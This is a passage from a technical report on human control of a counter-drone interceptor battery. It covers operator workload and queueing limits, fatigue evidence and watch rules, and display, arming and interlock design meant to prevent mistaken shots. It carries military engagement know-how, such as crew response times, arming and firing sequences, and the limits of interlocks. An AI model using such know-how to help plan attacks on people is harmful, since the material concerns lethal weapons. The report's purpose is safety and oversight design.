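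Cummings and Mitchell cite three works for the figure. One is a 2007 paper by Cummings and Guerlain, which reports an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight towards new targets. They managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks of varying complexity. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness suffered. Cummings and Guerlain compared this to the decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11, and concluded that 70% was a valid threshold that might apply more generally.

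This is reasonable evidence that very busy people make more mistakes, but weaker evidence for the 70% figure. The study tested only three group sizes, so the decline could have begun anywhere between 12 and 16 missiles. Also, the participants were choosing targets for their own missiles, while the battery's operator has to work out whether a label is right and may need to slow down well before reaching 70%.

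Waiting gives another reason for caution. Suppose that tracks arrive at random and the operator finishes each one before starting the next. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait, where *u* is utilisation:

> Average wait = *u* × 43 ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

The average wait is about 20 seconds at 48% utilisation and about 54 seconds at 72%, which is twice the 27 seconds the battery's crew can spare in a typical response. The average wait reaches 27 seconds at about 56% utilisation, and many individual tracks would wait longer. For this battery, a limit of 70% is too high even if the operator feels able to cope.

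Drones that attack together are even harder to handle. If two appear at once, the operator reaches the second after 43 seconds, and the crew typically responds to it after 43 + 63 = 106 seconds, but they have only 90. If five appear at once, the last waits 4 × 43 = 172 seconds before anyone looks at it. Checking all five keeps the operator busy for 215 seconds, which is only 6% of an hour, so the attack would look like a quiet period in the hourly log.

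The rule suggested earlier for the battery returns the launcher to control by consent if a light aircraft strays nearby during a mass attack. Given these figures, one tracking operator cannot keep up with five simultaneous drones under that rule. The specifier could add operators or let the crew assess a close formation as a group, though approving the group could include an aircraft that is not part of the formation. Otherwise the base needs another defence for the drones that get through.

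### One commander and 100 robots

These limits seem hard to reconcile with Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*. The claim comes from Adams and colleagues, who worked on OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In November 2021 their team deployed small drones and ground robots at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban training. A commander in a virtual-reality headset chose a task, such as surveying a building, and the software could pick the robots and plan their routes.

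Adams and colleagues collected data from two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system, over 12 shifts. Because of rain, four of the shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. They write in their abstract that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently".

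Some periods were harder than the average suggests. On the day important visitors came to watch, 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes indicated overload. The longest unbroken overload in any shift lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and occurred the next day, when a failing communications network had kept most of the robots on the ground. One commander felt "red lined" when the automatic selection could not be trusted. The automatic selection could assign real drones as well as simulated ones, and a wrong choice by hand might have endangered the safety crew near the real ones. The same commander also described "flying blind" when the robots' displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date.

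The number of robots was therefore a poor guide to workload, which depended more on how often the commander had to do the software's job. A specifier should test the battery's capacity with the link faulty or the classifier switched off, since a crew that manages eight tracks when both are working may manage only two when it has to identify them unaided.

The "100 robots" were the 103 different vehicles, including simulated ones, that the commander deployed over the shift on the visitors' day. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems, relayed messages and helped decide which tasks to issue. The robots found their targets by reading printed tags, so the commander had little reason to doubt an identification. Adams and colleagues accept that a system with more recognition errors might increase the workload.

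IEEE Spectrum quotes Adams as saying that in earlier studies, adding ground robots raised the operator's workload and often reduced performance. Her newer results show that good automation can ease that limit when the task is moving vehicles around, but they do not show that one person can check 100 possible targets.

### Whether AI aids reduce the work

The US Air Force has tested AI aids on a more closely related job in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants included air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. After the first experiment, an Air Force colonel said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025).

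The Air Force made more specific claims about the second experiment, held in Las Vegas in mid-2025. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software needed under ten seconds to make its recommendations and came up with 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* adds that the recommendations were "comparably accurate", but it summarises the American experiment and does not independently confirm this. Canada and the United Kingdom joined the third experiment, which Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, presents as part of a significant step forward for the series.

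These are official announcements, and Henley works for the Air Force unit that issued them. The ten seconds and the 30-fold increase measure what the software produced, not how long people took to check it. If a human team would have thought of two options and the software offers 60, a battle manager who spends an illustrative 10 seconds on each needs ten minutes to check them. Good software would rank the options and show only the best few, but the battle manager would then have to trust the ranking or spend time testing it. To support a claim about workload, the Air Force would need to publish how many crews took part, how long they spent checking, and how their workload compared with and without the aid.

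Cummings and Mitchell tested an aid that created work. This version of their software highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be busy and suggested schedule changes, which the operator then had to accept or reject. In the harder session, people using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and more drones had to queue for attention. Only three people used this version, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but someone specifying an interface could easily overlook the possibility that an aid will add work.

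Dismissing an aid's false alerts can take as much time as the aid saves. Suppose the battery receives 40 tracks an hour, each of which occupies the tracking operator for 43 seconds. A new aid gathers the camera image, altitude and speed in one place and cuts this to 28 seconds, which saves 40 × 15 = 600 seconds an hour. If each false alert takes 20 seconds to dismiss, 30 false alerts an hour would cancel the saving. Evaluators should therefore time the crew in realistic traffic with the aid on and with it off.

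A shorter check is an improvement only if it is as good as the longer one. If operators save time by accepting whatever the aid recommends, their measured workload will fall, but the risk of an unintended engagement will rise.

### A limit for the battery

The specifier can set the battery's workload limit by finding the load at which performance becomes unacceptable. Evaluators would start with one track every three minutes and shorten the interval in steps, with some drones arriving in groups of two to five. At each step they would count late responses and wrong shots, then collect NASA-TLX scores. The limit for that crew, display and mix of traffic is the highest load at which the crew still meets its targets for lateness and error. If crews perform equally well with two displays, the one with the lower NASA-TLX score is probably better, because it leaves the crew more spare capacity.

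In service, the limit should use quantities the console can measure in real time, such as the number of tracks waiting for a first look and how long the oldest has waited. For example, a rule might warn the commander when two tracks are waiting or one has waited 15 seconds. The commander could then call a second tracking operator or ask the base to use another defence. The system should not respond to a busy crew by switching to control by veto, because the crew would then have to catch the classifier's mistakes when it is least able to look for them.

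## Measuring fatigue and allowing for it

The battery's response times and its workload limit both depend on how alert the crew is. The specifier therefore needs to know how tired the crew will be in service, how much that will slow them, and which rules or design changes would compensate for it.

### Four causes of fatigue

Suppose the illustrative battery's tracking operator has slept five hours a night for a week, got up at 10:00 and took over the console at midnight. By 04:00, four things are reducing that person's capacity:

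- *sleep loss*, from the week of short nights;
- *time awake*, which has reached 18 hours;
- *time of day*, because the body's daily rhythm lowers alertness in the small hours;
- *time on task*, after four hours of watching the screen.

Time on task, time awake and accumulated sleep loss need different remedies. A break from the screen relieves fatigue from time on task, which affects even rested people, but it does not replace lost sleep. A good night's sleep ends a long stretch awake but may not make up for a week of short nights.

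The causes of fatigue also make each other worse. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, rested volunteers performed about equally well throughout a 16-hour day, but volunteers who had stayed up for 21 hours became sleepier, less vigilant and slower in the early morning. A night watch is therefore most dangerous for people who start it short of sleep, and a trial that puts a rested crew on a single night watch will miss much of the problem.

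### The vigilance test

The psychomotor vigilance test measures how reliably a person reacts. The person watches a small display for ten minutes. Every few seconds, at random intervals, a counter starts, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) used two scores from the test: the number of *lapses*, which are responses longer than 500 milliseconds, and the average of the fastest 10% of responses, which shows whether a person has slowed down even at their best.

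The test suits repeated use because people improve very little with practice, so a worse score probably means the person is more tired. A crew could take a three-minute version before a watch.

Half a second makes no difference to a response that takes the battery's crew 63 seconds. Lapses matter because they indicate unstable attention, and in very tired people some last long enough for the person to miss an alert. The test resembles only the first step of the crew's response, noticing the track. An operator could pass it and still misjudge a label, so a specifier should use it to estimate how tired a crew is and measure the crew's decisions separately.

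### Sleep diaries and wrist monitors

A sleep diary can help show why someone is tired, which a vigilance score does not. The person writes down when they went to bed, woke up and napped, and what disturbed their sleep. Diaries are cheap, but people misremember or give the answer they think their superiors want. After the carrier USS Harry S. Truman hit a merchant ship in February 2025, investigators concluded that sailors who reported five to seven hours of sleep were probably overstating it, according to Military Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors*.

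A wrist monitor records movement, and software estimates sleep from the periods of stillness. This method does not depend on memory, but it can mistake lying awake for sleep. A monitor and a sleep diary used together partly correct each other. If the monitor shows seven hours of sleep and the diary records two hours of lying awake because of a generator, the person probably slept closer to five hours.

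Simply asking operators how tired they feel is much less reliable, as an experiment on short sleep showed.

### Fourteen nights of short sleep

Van Dongen et al. (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 35 of them to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed per night for 14 nights. The other 13 went without sleep for three nights. They kept everyone under observation, whereas volunteers in some earlier studies that found little harm from short sleep had been free to nap or drink coffee at home.

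Performance declined steadily on every task in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, and it declined fastest in the 4-hour group. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the 6-hour group ended with about as many lapses as people who had missed one whole night's sleep. The 4-hour group's deficits were comparable to those after two nights without sleep. The 8-hour group showed no reliable decline.

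The volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness rose over the first few days and then only slightly, even as their lapses kept increasing. The ratings also did not differ clearly between the 6-hour and 4-hour groups. An operator who believes they have got used to short nights after ten of them may therefore be wrong.

Van Dongen et al. found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. Someone who spends 6 hours in bed is up for 18 hours, an excess of 2.16 hours a day, or about 30 hours over 14 days. The relationship is an average for young, healthy people doing simple tasks, and it does not mean that an operator becomes unsafe after 16 hours awake.

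Another laboratory study, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), gave 66 volunteers 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed each night for a week. The 3-hour group's performance got steadily worse. The 5-hour and 7-hour groups slowed and then levelled off, which suggests that people can adapt to moderately short sleep, though at a lower level of performance. Three nights of 8 hours in bed did not bring them back to normal. A weekend off may therefore be too short for a crew to recover from a week of hard watches.

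Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) found in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* that some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others. Evaluators should therefore compare each operator's vigilance score with the same person's score when rested, and should not assume that results from a trial of three resilient people apply to every crew.

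### The SAFTE model

Planners need to predict fatigue before anyone stands a watch. The US military has long used a model called SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), which Hursh, Redmond and colleagues described in *Fatigue models for applied research in warfighting* (2004). Its main inputs are a person's sleep and wake times. If nobody has recorded these, software can estimate them from the work schedule.

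The model treats sleep as a reservoir. It drains at a constant rate while the person is awake, and a full reservoir would last 96 hours. Sleep refills it, faster when the level is low. The model then adjusts for the daily rhythm, which is lowest in the early morning and has a larger effect when the reservoir is depleted. It also subtracts a little for grogginess just after waking. The output is *effectiveness*, a percentage of the person's rested performance:

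> Effectiveness = reservoir level + daily rhythm − grogginess

Suppose the battery's commander wakes at 07:00 with a full reservoir and stays up. By 01:00, after 18 hours, the reservoir has fallen by 18 ÷ 96 = 19%, to 81%. The daily rhythm subtracts about 4 points, so effectiveness is 77%. By 04:00 the reservoir is at 78% and the rhythm subtracts about 10 points, so effectiveness is 68%. Effectiveness falls 9 points in those three hours, mostly because of the time of day.

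The first figure is close to that in US Navy guidance, which warns that effectiveness falls to 75% or less after 18 hours awake. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, since the Navy may have taken its figure from similar calculations.

Better evidence comes from railways. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006), in *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*, ran the model on crews' work histories for the 30 days before each of about 1,400 train accidents. Accidents caused by human error became more likely as predicted effectiveness fell, but accidents with other causes, such as broken track, did not. This suggests that the model can rank work schedules by risk, even though the researchers had to estimate when the crews slept.

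SAFTE predicts fatigue for an average person. It misses the individual differences described above, so its predictions do not establish whether a particular person is fit for duty. It also omits how busy or monotonous the watch is. When Van Dongen compared several fatigue models with laboratory data in 2004, they had difficulty predicting the effects of many nights of short sleep in a row, the most common pattern in the armed forces. The specifier can therefore use SAFTE to rule out bad watch schedules, but needs to test any remaining schedule in a trial before accepting it.

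### How tired military crews are

Drone crews are a close comparison for the battery's crew because they also sit at consoles and watch for rare events. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008) surveyed US Air Force Predator crews whose shift schedule had changed after an earlier survey found severe fatigue. The change had brought little improvement. About 40% of the crew members reported a moderate to high chance of falling asleep at the controls of an armed aircraft. Their estimates may be low, because people usually understate their fatigue, especially when admitting it could harm their careers.

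Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011) studied emotional exhaustion among Predator and Reaper crews. Emotional exhaustion is a feeling of being worn out by the job, and sleep alone may not cure it. The crews blamed long hours, rotating shifts and too few staff more than they blamed combat.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has found that personnel across the forces are short of sleep. Its *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimated that only 14% of surface-ship officers got at least 7 hours of sleep a day on their latest deployment, and that 67% got 5 hours or less. *Navy Readiness* (2023) reported that the surface force averaged 5.25 hours, although Navy policy requires that sailors have the opportunity to sleep 7.5.

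GAO's *Military Readiness* (2024) looked at jobs with a high risk of fatigue, including remote pilots and nuclear missile crews. Of 190 officers, 26% reported sleeping less than 6 hours a night. Only 14% of the people GAO approached gave usable answers, so the 26% figure may not hold for everyone in those jobs. An Army remote pilot wrote that, with all the extra duties, "you are generally sleep deprived always".

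The most recent figures are in *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds* (Seck, 2026), which reports on surveys of nearly 16,000 sailors between 2021 and 2024. The sailors, who did not include aircraft carrier crews, slept an average of 5.4 hours and thought they needed 7.7. The average sleep is almost the same as in the earlier figures, so a specifier should expect crews to arrive on watch short of sleep unless the buyer can show otherwise.

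### USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. No AI was involved, but fatigue, poor training and a confusing interface all contributed.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor at the next console to take over the speed. While transferring the throttles, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to that console too. The helmsman's wheel stopped working, and he mistakenly reported that the ship had lost steering.

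The ship was in a backup steering mode that let one console take control without confirmation at the other. The throttles for the two propeller shafts were no longer linked on the touchscreen. When the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only the left shaft slowed at first, which made the ship turn further left. The crew had about three minutes between the report of lost steering and the collision.

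Several people on the bridge had come temporarily from another ship with different steering controls, and had received too little training on the ones they were now using. The bridge team had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. GAO, quoted by The Washington Times (2021), concluded that lack of sleep had impaired the crews' situation awareness and ability to react to an emergency, both here and in the USS Fitzgerald collision two months earlier.

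The safety board mainly blamed weak Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and poor procedures. No one can say whether a rested crew would have found the steering in time, but each weakness made the others more dangerous. A well-trained sailor might have known where to look even when tired, and a display that clearly showed which console had control might have been enough for an untrained one. The battery has a similar hazard if one console can take over the launcher from another. Both the person giving up control and the person receiving it should have to confirm the transfer, and evaluators should test it with tired crews.

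### The battery with a tired crew

In the original time calculation, the crew had 90 seconds to act, the median response took 63 seconds, and about 11% of responses were late. If fatigue makes every human step take 20% longer, the median rises to 63 × 1.2 = 75.6 seconds. With the same spread, the 90-second limit is now ln(90 ÷ 75.6) ÷ 0.287 = 0.61 standard deviations above the median, so about 27% of responses are late.

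A 20% slowdown therefore more than doubles the failures, because the typical response was already close to the limit. The 20% is illustrative. SAFTE's figure of 68% would imply a larger slowdown on a vigilance test, but three people talking on an intercom may not slow down by the same proportion.

Tired people also become less consistent, according to the review *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss*. If the spread (σ) grew from 0.287 to, say, 0.35, about 31% of responses would be late.

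Changes suggested earlier for a rested crew would help a tired one too:

| Change | Late responses, rested | Late responses, tired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 27% |
| Declare drones at 7 km instead of 6 km | 3% | 10% |
| Halve the time for consulting | 3% | 11% |

Showing flight information beside the track might halve the time spent consulting it. A tired crew would then do about as well as a rested crew does with the original design. A specifier who has tested only rested crews might reject the change because saving ten seconds doesn't seem to justify the expense.

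Slower work also makes queues longer. If tracks arrive at random, one every 90 seconds on average, and each takes the tracking operator 51.6 seconds instead of 43, the average wait rises from about 20 seconds to 35. The battery's workload limit should therefore be based on tests with crews who are as tired as they will be in service.

### Watch, rest and relief rules

American forces already limit working hours in many jobs. GAO lists several of the rules:

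| Job | Longest duty | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Army air traffic controllers | 8 hours as standard, 10 at most | 8 hours before each shift, and 24 hours off each week |
| Crews handling munitions and missiles | 12 hours | 8 hours before the next shift |
| Navy and Air Force aircrew | Not given | Usually 12 hours before flight duty, with a chance to sleep for 8 |

The aircrew rule is the best model for rest because it leaves time for meals and travel as well as sleep, and people with only eight hours off duty can't sleep for all eight. Air traffic control is the closest model for how long a watch should last.

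These limits determine how many people the battery needs. A week has 168 hours, so two crews would each stand 84 hours of watch and three crews would each stand 56. The Truman's bridge watchstanders were on the first pattern, with six hours on and six off, and told investigators that they slept two to four hours a day. The Navy's own staffing model assumes 56 hours. The battery therefore needs at least three crews of three people, with others to cover illness and leave. A first draft of the rule might read:

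> *Each person shall have 12 hours off duty before a watch, with a quiet, dark place to sleep. A watch shall last no more than 8 hours and start at the same time every day. The tracking operator shall change places with another qualified person every hour. Anyone who has been awake for 16 hours shall be relieved as soon as a rested replacement arrives. Between 02:00 and 06:00, the commander may select control by veto only if a second tracking operator is on watch.*

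The figures are illustrative. Working the same hours lets the body settle into a daily rhythm, although people on permanent nights often go back to a daytime pattern on their days off. The night restriction applies to veto because a drowsy operator may fail to stop a wrong shot.

The rule should count all duties, not just hours at the console. A Marine Corps pilot told GAO that squadrons met the rest rule before flights by piling other work onto the days between flights, which caused "planned periods of sleep deprivation". A tired commander may be the last to recognise their own fatigue, so someone outside the crew, such as the base's duty officer, should be able to relieve them.

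Naps may help on nights when the rule fails. HealthDay's *Napping Opportunity May Improve Clinical Performance of Anesthesia Residents* (2026) reports that French researchers gave some junior anaesthetists a chance to nap for 30 minutes after a 24-hour shift. In a simulated crisis, this group scored 7.4% higher than those not offered a nap. They showed better leadership and use of resources but no significant difference in technical skill, and the main analysis had only 27 participants. The battery should also give people time to wake up fully before they return to the console.

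Tasks and alerts can also be designed for tired operators. The crew should do software updates and equipment checks in the daytime where possible. An urgent alert should combine sound with a visible cue and go to a second person if nobody acknowledges it within, say, 10 seconds. Safe operation should not depend on a tired operator remembering which mode the launcher was in hours earlier.

### Monitoring by wearable or camera

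A wearable can estimate how much an operator slept before a watch, and a camera can detect drooping eyelids during it. GAO counted 48 US military research projects that used wearables to collect sleep data between 2017 and 2023. One Navy programme, CREW, gives the results to sailors, schedulers and ship leaders in near real time. It has worked with 15 ships and other seagoing commands but lacked the money to expand. According to GAO, by January 2026 the Navy expected to have a plan for funding and introducing a fatigue-management system by September 2027.

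False alarms limit what such devices can do. Suppose an operator is dangerously tired in 10 of 100 watches. A device that catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other watches would raise 8 true alarms and 9 false ones, and would miss 2 cases. If every alarm took someone off the console, the battery would lose more fit operators than unfit ones. An alarm should prompt a short vigilance test and a conversation with the duty officer. No one should refuse an operator's request to be relieved because the device has raised no alarm.

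Wearables also collect information about operators' health and what they do off duty. If commanders can use the data for discipline or promotion, operators have a reason not to wear the device or to give it to someone better rested. The data can also help an enemy. In 2018, a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava exposed the layout of military bases. A camera fixed to the console collects less information about private life, but it detects fatigue only once the operator is already drowsy, and glasses or poor light can make it less accurate.

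The specification can reduce these drawbacks by keeping the data on a local system, deleting it after a set period and showing the commander only whether someone needs a check. It should also establish in advance whether accident investigators may see the records. Monitoring does not replace having enough people, since a warning at 03:00 is of little use if nobody can take over.

### The objection from combat

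Officers may object that an enemy can attack before the crew has finished sleeping. Pentagon policy partly allows for this, since the services are to plan for 7 hours of sleep in every 24 only "as mission requirements permit". A tired crew may also be better than no crew. If an attack lasts all night and the relief crew cannot reach the battery, a rule that forced the operators to leave would endanger the base.

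But much of the fatigue GAO found has causes other than the enemy. In a 2022 Navy survey, the two leading causes were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. Enlisted crews were also 15% below the required number in September 2020. Combat makes these problems worse, but commanders and budget officials could reduce them before a deployment. In *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy*, Cordle (2026), a retired Navy captain who campaigns for better rest policies, notes that people as tired as the Truman's bridge crew would not have been allowed to fly a plane.

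The battery's rule should therefore allow exceptions, with conditions. The base commander could extend a watch for up to 4 hours at a time, but would have to record the reason, keep the launcher under control by consent and tell the base to expect more drones to get through. If the log shows an extension every night for two weeks, the base is short of staff and needs either another crew or fewer hours of cover from the battery.

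## Designing displays and controls against unintended engagements

A tired crew with 90 seconds to act has little time to search for an altitude or work out which mode the launcher is in. The screen should show both where the crew is already looking. The controls should make a mistaken shot hard to fire and easy to stop.

In one example, the illustrative battery tracks a light aircraft with a failed transponder flying towards the base at 50 metres per second and a height of 400 metres. Drones here usually stay below 150 metres, but the classifier labels the aircraft a hostile drone. The launcher is under control by consent, and the crew works at its median speed.

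| Time | What the screen shows | What the crew does | Error the design blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 s | One alert, the launcher's mode and what happens if nobody acts | Tracking operator selects the track | Missing the track, or assuming the launcher will deal with it |
| 5–30 s | Label, altitude, speed, camera image and identification reply, with any conflict marked | Tracking operator confirms or corrects the label | Accepting a label that other evidence contradicts |
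| 30–50 s | Friendly forces, known flights and no-fire areas, with the age of each report | Commander checks them and calls air traffic control | Firing at or over someone the orders protect |
| 50–60 s | Track number, evidence and any failed safety check | Commander arms the launcher for this track | Approving the wrong track or relying on old data |
| 60–63 s | The armed track, highlighted on every console | Fire-control operator fires | Launching by accident |
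| 63–73 s | Countdown to launch, then to impact | Anyone who sees a mistake presses stop | Hitting an object the crew has recognised too late |

Suppose the crew overlooks the altitude and launches an interceptor at 68 seconds. At 69 seconds the aircraft is 2,550 metres from the base, and the tracking operator can make out a cockpit on the camera. The operator presses stop at 70 seconds, and the interceptor turns away with 3 seconds to spare. The earlier steps should have prevented the launch, but any of them can fail, so the battery also needs a way to stop an interceptor in flight.

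### Two military standards

Two American standards help turn this table into contract requirements. MIL-STD-1472 covers human engineering, including screens and controls. MIL-STD-882 covers system safety, and the Department of Defense requires its use for weapons under Directive 3000.09.

Intertek Inform's *Human Engineering* (2020) lists revision H of MIL-STD-1472, from September 2020, as current. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, from September 2023, as the latest version. That version may not last. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it, adopting an industry standard or cancelling it. Editions should therefore be checked, and a contract should name the edition and date.

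MIL-STD-882 ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. Designers should eliminate it if they can. Otherwise they should reduce the risk by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then by adding warnings, and last by relying on procedures and training. For the light aircraft, closing the airspace would rank near the top, and adding a line to the crew's manual would rank at the bottom. A supplier has a reason to start at the bottom, because adding that line costs little.

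The 2012 edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, added techniques for software safety, in which the required effort depends on how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hazard. Display software can fall into a demanding category if a person must act immediately on what it shows to prevent an accident. The battery's stop display would probably qualify, so the buyer can ask for analysis of its code as well as a demonstration.

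If a contract cites the standard without naming any of its tasks, only sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, according to AcqNotes. The contract should therefore name the tasks the supplier must perform, such as functional hazard analysis.

A claim to comply with MIL-STD-1472 can also cover less than it seems to. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces the standard's section on information systems and rates a kit of screen components for space software against it. The kit's makers marked the rules on destructive commands and system response times "not applicable", explaining that the application's developer is often responsible for such rules. A battery supplier using a compliant kit still has to show that the finished console complies.

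### What the launcher will do next

MIL-STD-1472 requires information on modes to be accessible to users "either automatically or by request as needed". A supplier could meet that rule with a status page two menus down. The battery's specification should instead require every console to show the current mode at all times, along with what the system will do in that mode. In consent mode, the display might read "Holding fire until the commander approves", and in veto mode, "Will fire at track 14 in 12 seconds unless stopped". A tired operator who has forgotten what "veto" means can still understand the second message.

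The battery will also have a training mode, in which the crew practises on simulated drones. An operator who believes a live launcher is still in training mode could fire it while meaning only to practise. NASA requires an explicit command to change between simulation, test and operational modes in its spacecraft. The battery should adopt the same rule and electrically disconnect the launcher while simulated tracks are on the screen. It should also put a coloured border around those tracks, with the word "TRAINING" for operators who are colour-blind.

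### Evidence beside the label

The altitude, speed and camera image beside the label must be easy to read. MIL-STD-1472 prohibits hiding critical data behind scrolling or making users convert it in their heads, so the altitude should always be visible, in the units the crew uses. The standard also limits numbers that people must read reliably to one update a second. An arrow can show whether the object is climbing or descending, a distinction the crew of Vincennes got wrong.

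The display should show the source and age of each piece of identification data. A drone covers a kilometre in 20 seconds, so if two tracks have crossed, a 20-second-old reply may belong to the other object. "Friendly reply, own receiver, 2 seconds ago" is much better evidence than "Friendly, network, 40 seconds ago", but a simpler display would show both as friendly.

When sensors conflict, the display should show what each one found rather than combine the results into one score. With the light aircraft, the radar measures a speed typical of a drone, the altitude is unusual and the camera image is unclear. The display should mark the altitude as the item that doesn't fit, because it is the most useful clue and a combined score of 70% would hide it.

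Reports of friendly positions also go out of date. If a friendly drone can fly at 30 metres per second and last reported its position 12 seconds ago, it could be anywhere within 12 × 30 = 360 metres of that position. The map can show this area as a circle that grows until the next report. No-fire areas should apply to the interceptor's path as well as to the target, since an interceptor that misses could land on a village.

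### Confidence that matches accuracy

Classifiers usually produce a score with each label, and operators tend to read a score of 90% as a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right. The score is *calibrated* if that reading is correct. To check, evaluators collect all the tracks labelled hostile with a score of about 90% and count how many were hostile. If only 72 out of 100 were, the console should not show 90%.

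A score calibrated in a trial can still mislead the crew in service. Suppose the developer calibrates it on a test range where half the tracks are hostile. A score of 90% there means odds of 9 to 1, so the sensor evidence has multiplied the starting odds of 1 to 1 by nine. On an ordinary day at the base, only one track in 20 is hostile, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. If the classifier works equally well in both places, the same evidence now gives odds of 9 to 19, or about 32%, and about two out of three tracks with this score would not be hostile.

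The supplier should therefore recalibrate the score for local traffic. The recalibrated score would still be too low during a mass attack, when most tracks are hostile, so the display should show the traffic mix on which the score is based. "About 1 in 3 tracks like this were hostile last month" is clearer than "32.1%", and MIL-STD-1472 limits displayed precision to what the user needs. An estimate from 100 tracks would not justify the decimal anyway, because its uncertainty is roughly 9 percentage points either way.

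Calibration also does not protect the crew in conditions nobody tested. If the trials covered visibility only down to 3 km and fog has reduced it to 1 km, the console should warn that visibility is below the tested range and keep requiring the crew's consent to fire. A simple check like this works for weather, speed and altitude but would not catch an unfamiliar type of aircraft on a clear day. Other software can flag sensor readings unlike the training data. It will miss some and raise false alarms, so evaluators need to test it as well. The Department of Defense requires the services to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, so the console should log these warnings to show when the battery has encountered such changes.

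### Arming, firing and interlocks

*Arming* makes the launcher ready and *firing* releases the interceptor. On the battery, the commander arms the launcher for one numbered track by turning a guarded switch, and the fire-control operator presses a separate button to fire. Because the controls are in different places and need different movements, a bumped elbow or a double tap cannot both arm and fire the launcher. Arming should lapse after a set time, for example 30 seconds, or as soon as the track's label changes.

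Requiring a second person to approve each shot adds little protection if both people rely on the same label. Suppose the commander misses 10% of wrong labels. If the fire-control operator independently missed 10% as well, only 1% would get past both. But an operator who sees the same screen and knows the commander has approved might catch just one in five of the commander's misses, so 8% would get through. The two should check different evidence, such as flight information for the commander and the camera for the operator. They should also check it in parallel, because if a second check added 5 seconds to the median response, late responses would rise from 11% to about 16%.

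An *interlock* prevents an action unless certain conditions hold. The battery's launcher could refuse to fire unless:

- its link to the crew is working and the radar picture is less than 2 seconds old;
- the track has not sent a friendly reply;
- the track and the interceptor's path are clear of no-fire areas;
- the track number and label match those the commander armed.

Fatigue does not affect interlocks, and MIL-STD-882 ranks them above warnings. But they can check only the data the system has. These four would let the crew fire at the light aircraft, because it sends no reply and is outside every no-fire area. They can also block a valid shot if a map is out of date. The commander needs to be able to override some of them, and each override should apply to one shot and show on every console. If valid shots are often blocked, crews may start overriding the interlocks by habit, so evaluators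 should count overrides and fix what causes them.

### The "are you sure?" box

NASA requires operators to confirm hazardous or irreversible commands so that nobody issues one by accident. MIL-STD-1472 requires the system to show the consequences of a destructive command before the user confirms it. The obvious way to comply is to display an "Are you sure?" prompt before every shot.

A box that asks "Are you sure?" before the operator fires works for a while, but after 200 practice shots in which "yes" was always right, pressing it becomes part of the movement of firing. The box also gives the operator no new information, so someone who has mistaken a light aircraft for a drone will still press "yes".

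Requiring separate actions to arm and fire already protects against an accidental press. The console should interrupt the crew only when something has changed or does not fit, and it should display the specific problem: "Track 14 is at 400 m. Drones here usually fly below 150 m." The buttons should read "Hold fire" and "Fire at track 14" instead of "No" and "Yes", with neither selected in advance. The MIL-STD-1472 rule that users can accept a default value with a single keystroke suits a data-entry form, but the specification should state that it does not apply to a proposed shot.

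### Stopping a shot

Everyone in the battery is allowed to stop a shot, so every console needs a stop control that works with one press. To protect data the user has entered, MIL-STD-1472 requires a confirmation step when an abort would discard it. A supplier might therefore add a confirmation step to the stop control too, even though the rule wasn't meant for stopping a shot. In the example, the operator stopped the interceptor with 3 seconds to spare, and a 2-second confirmation would have left 1 second.

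A stop control that is easy to press is also easy to press by mistake. If someone bumps it just after the fire order at 63 seconds, the commander might need 8 seconds to notice and release the track. The crew could then fire again at 71 seconds, before the 90-second limit. An accidental stop does more harm after launch, because it wastes an interceptor, and it does the most harm in a slow engagement that leaves no time for another shot. A raised rim around the button and some distance from the fire control would prevent most accidents without slowing a deliberate stop. A control that stops the whole battery should have a hinged cover, because pressing it leaves the base undefended.

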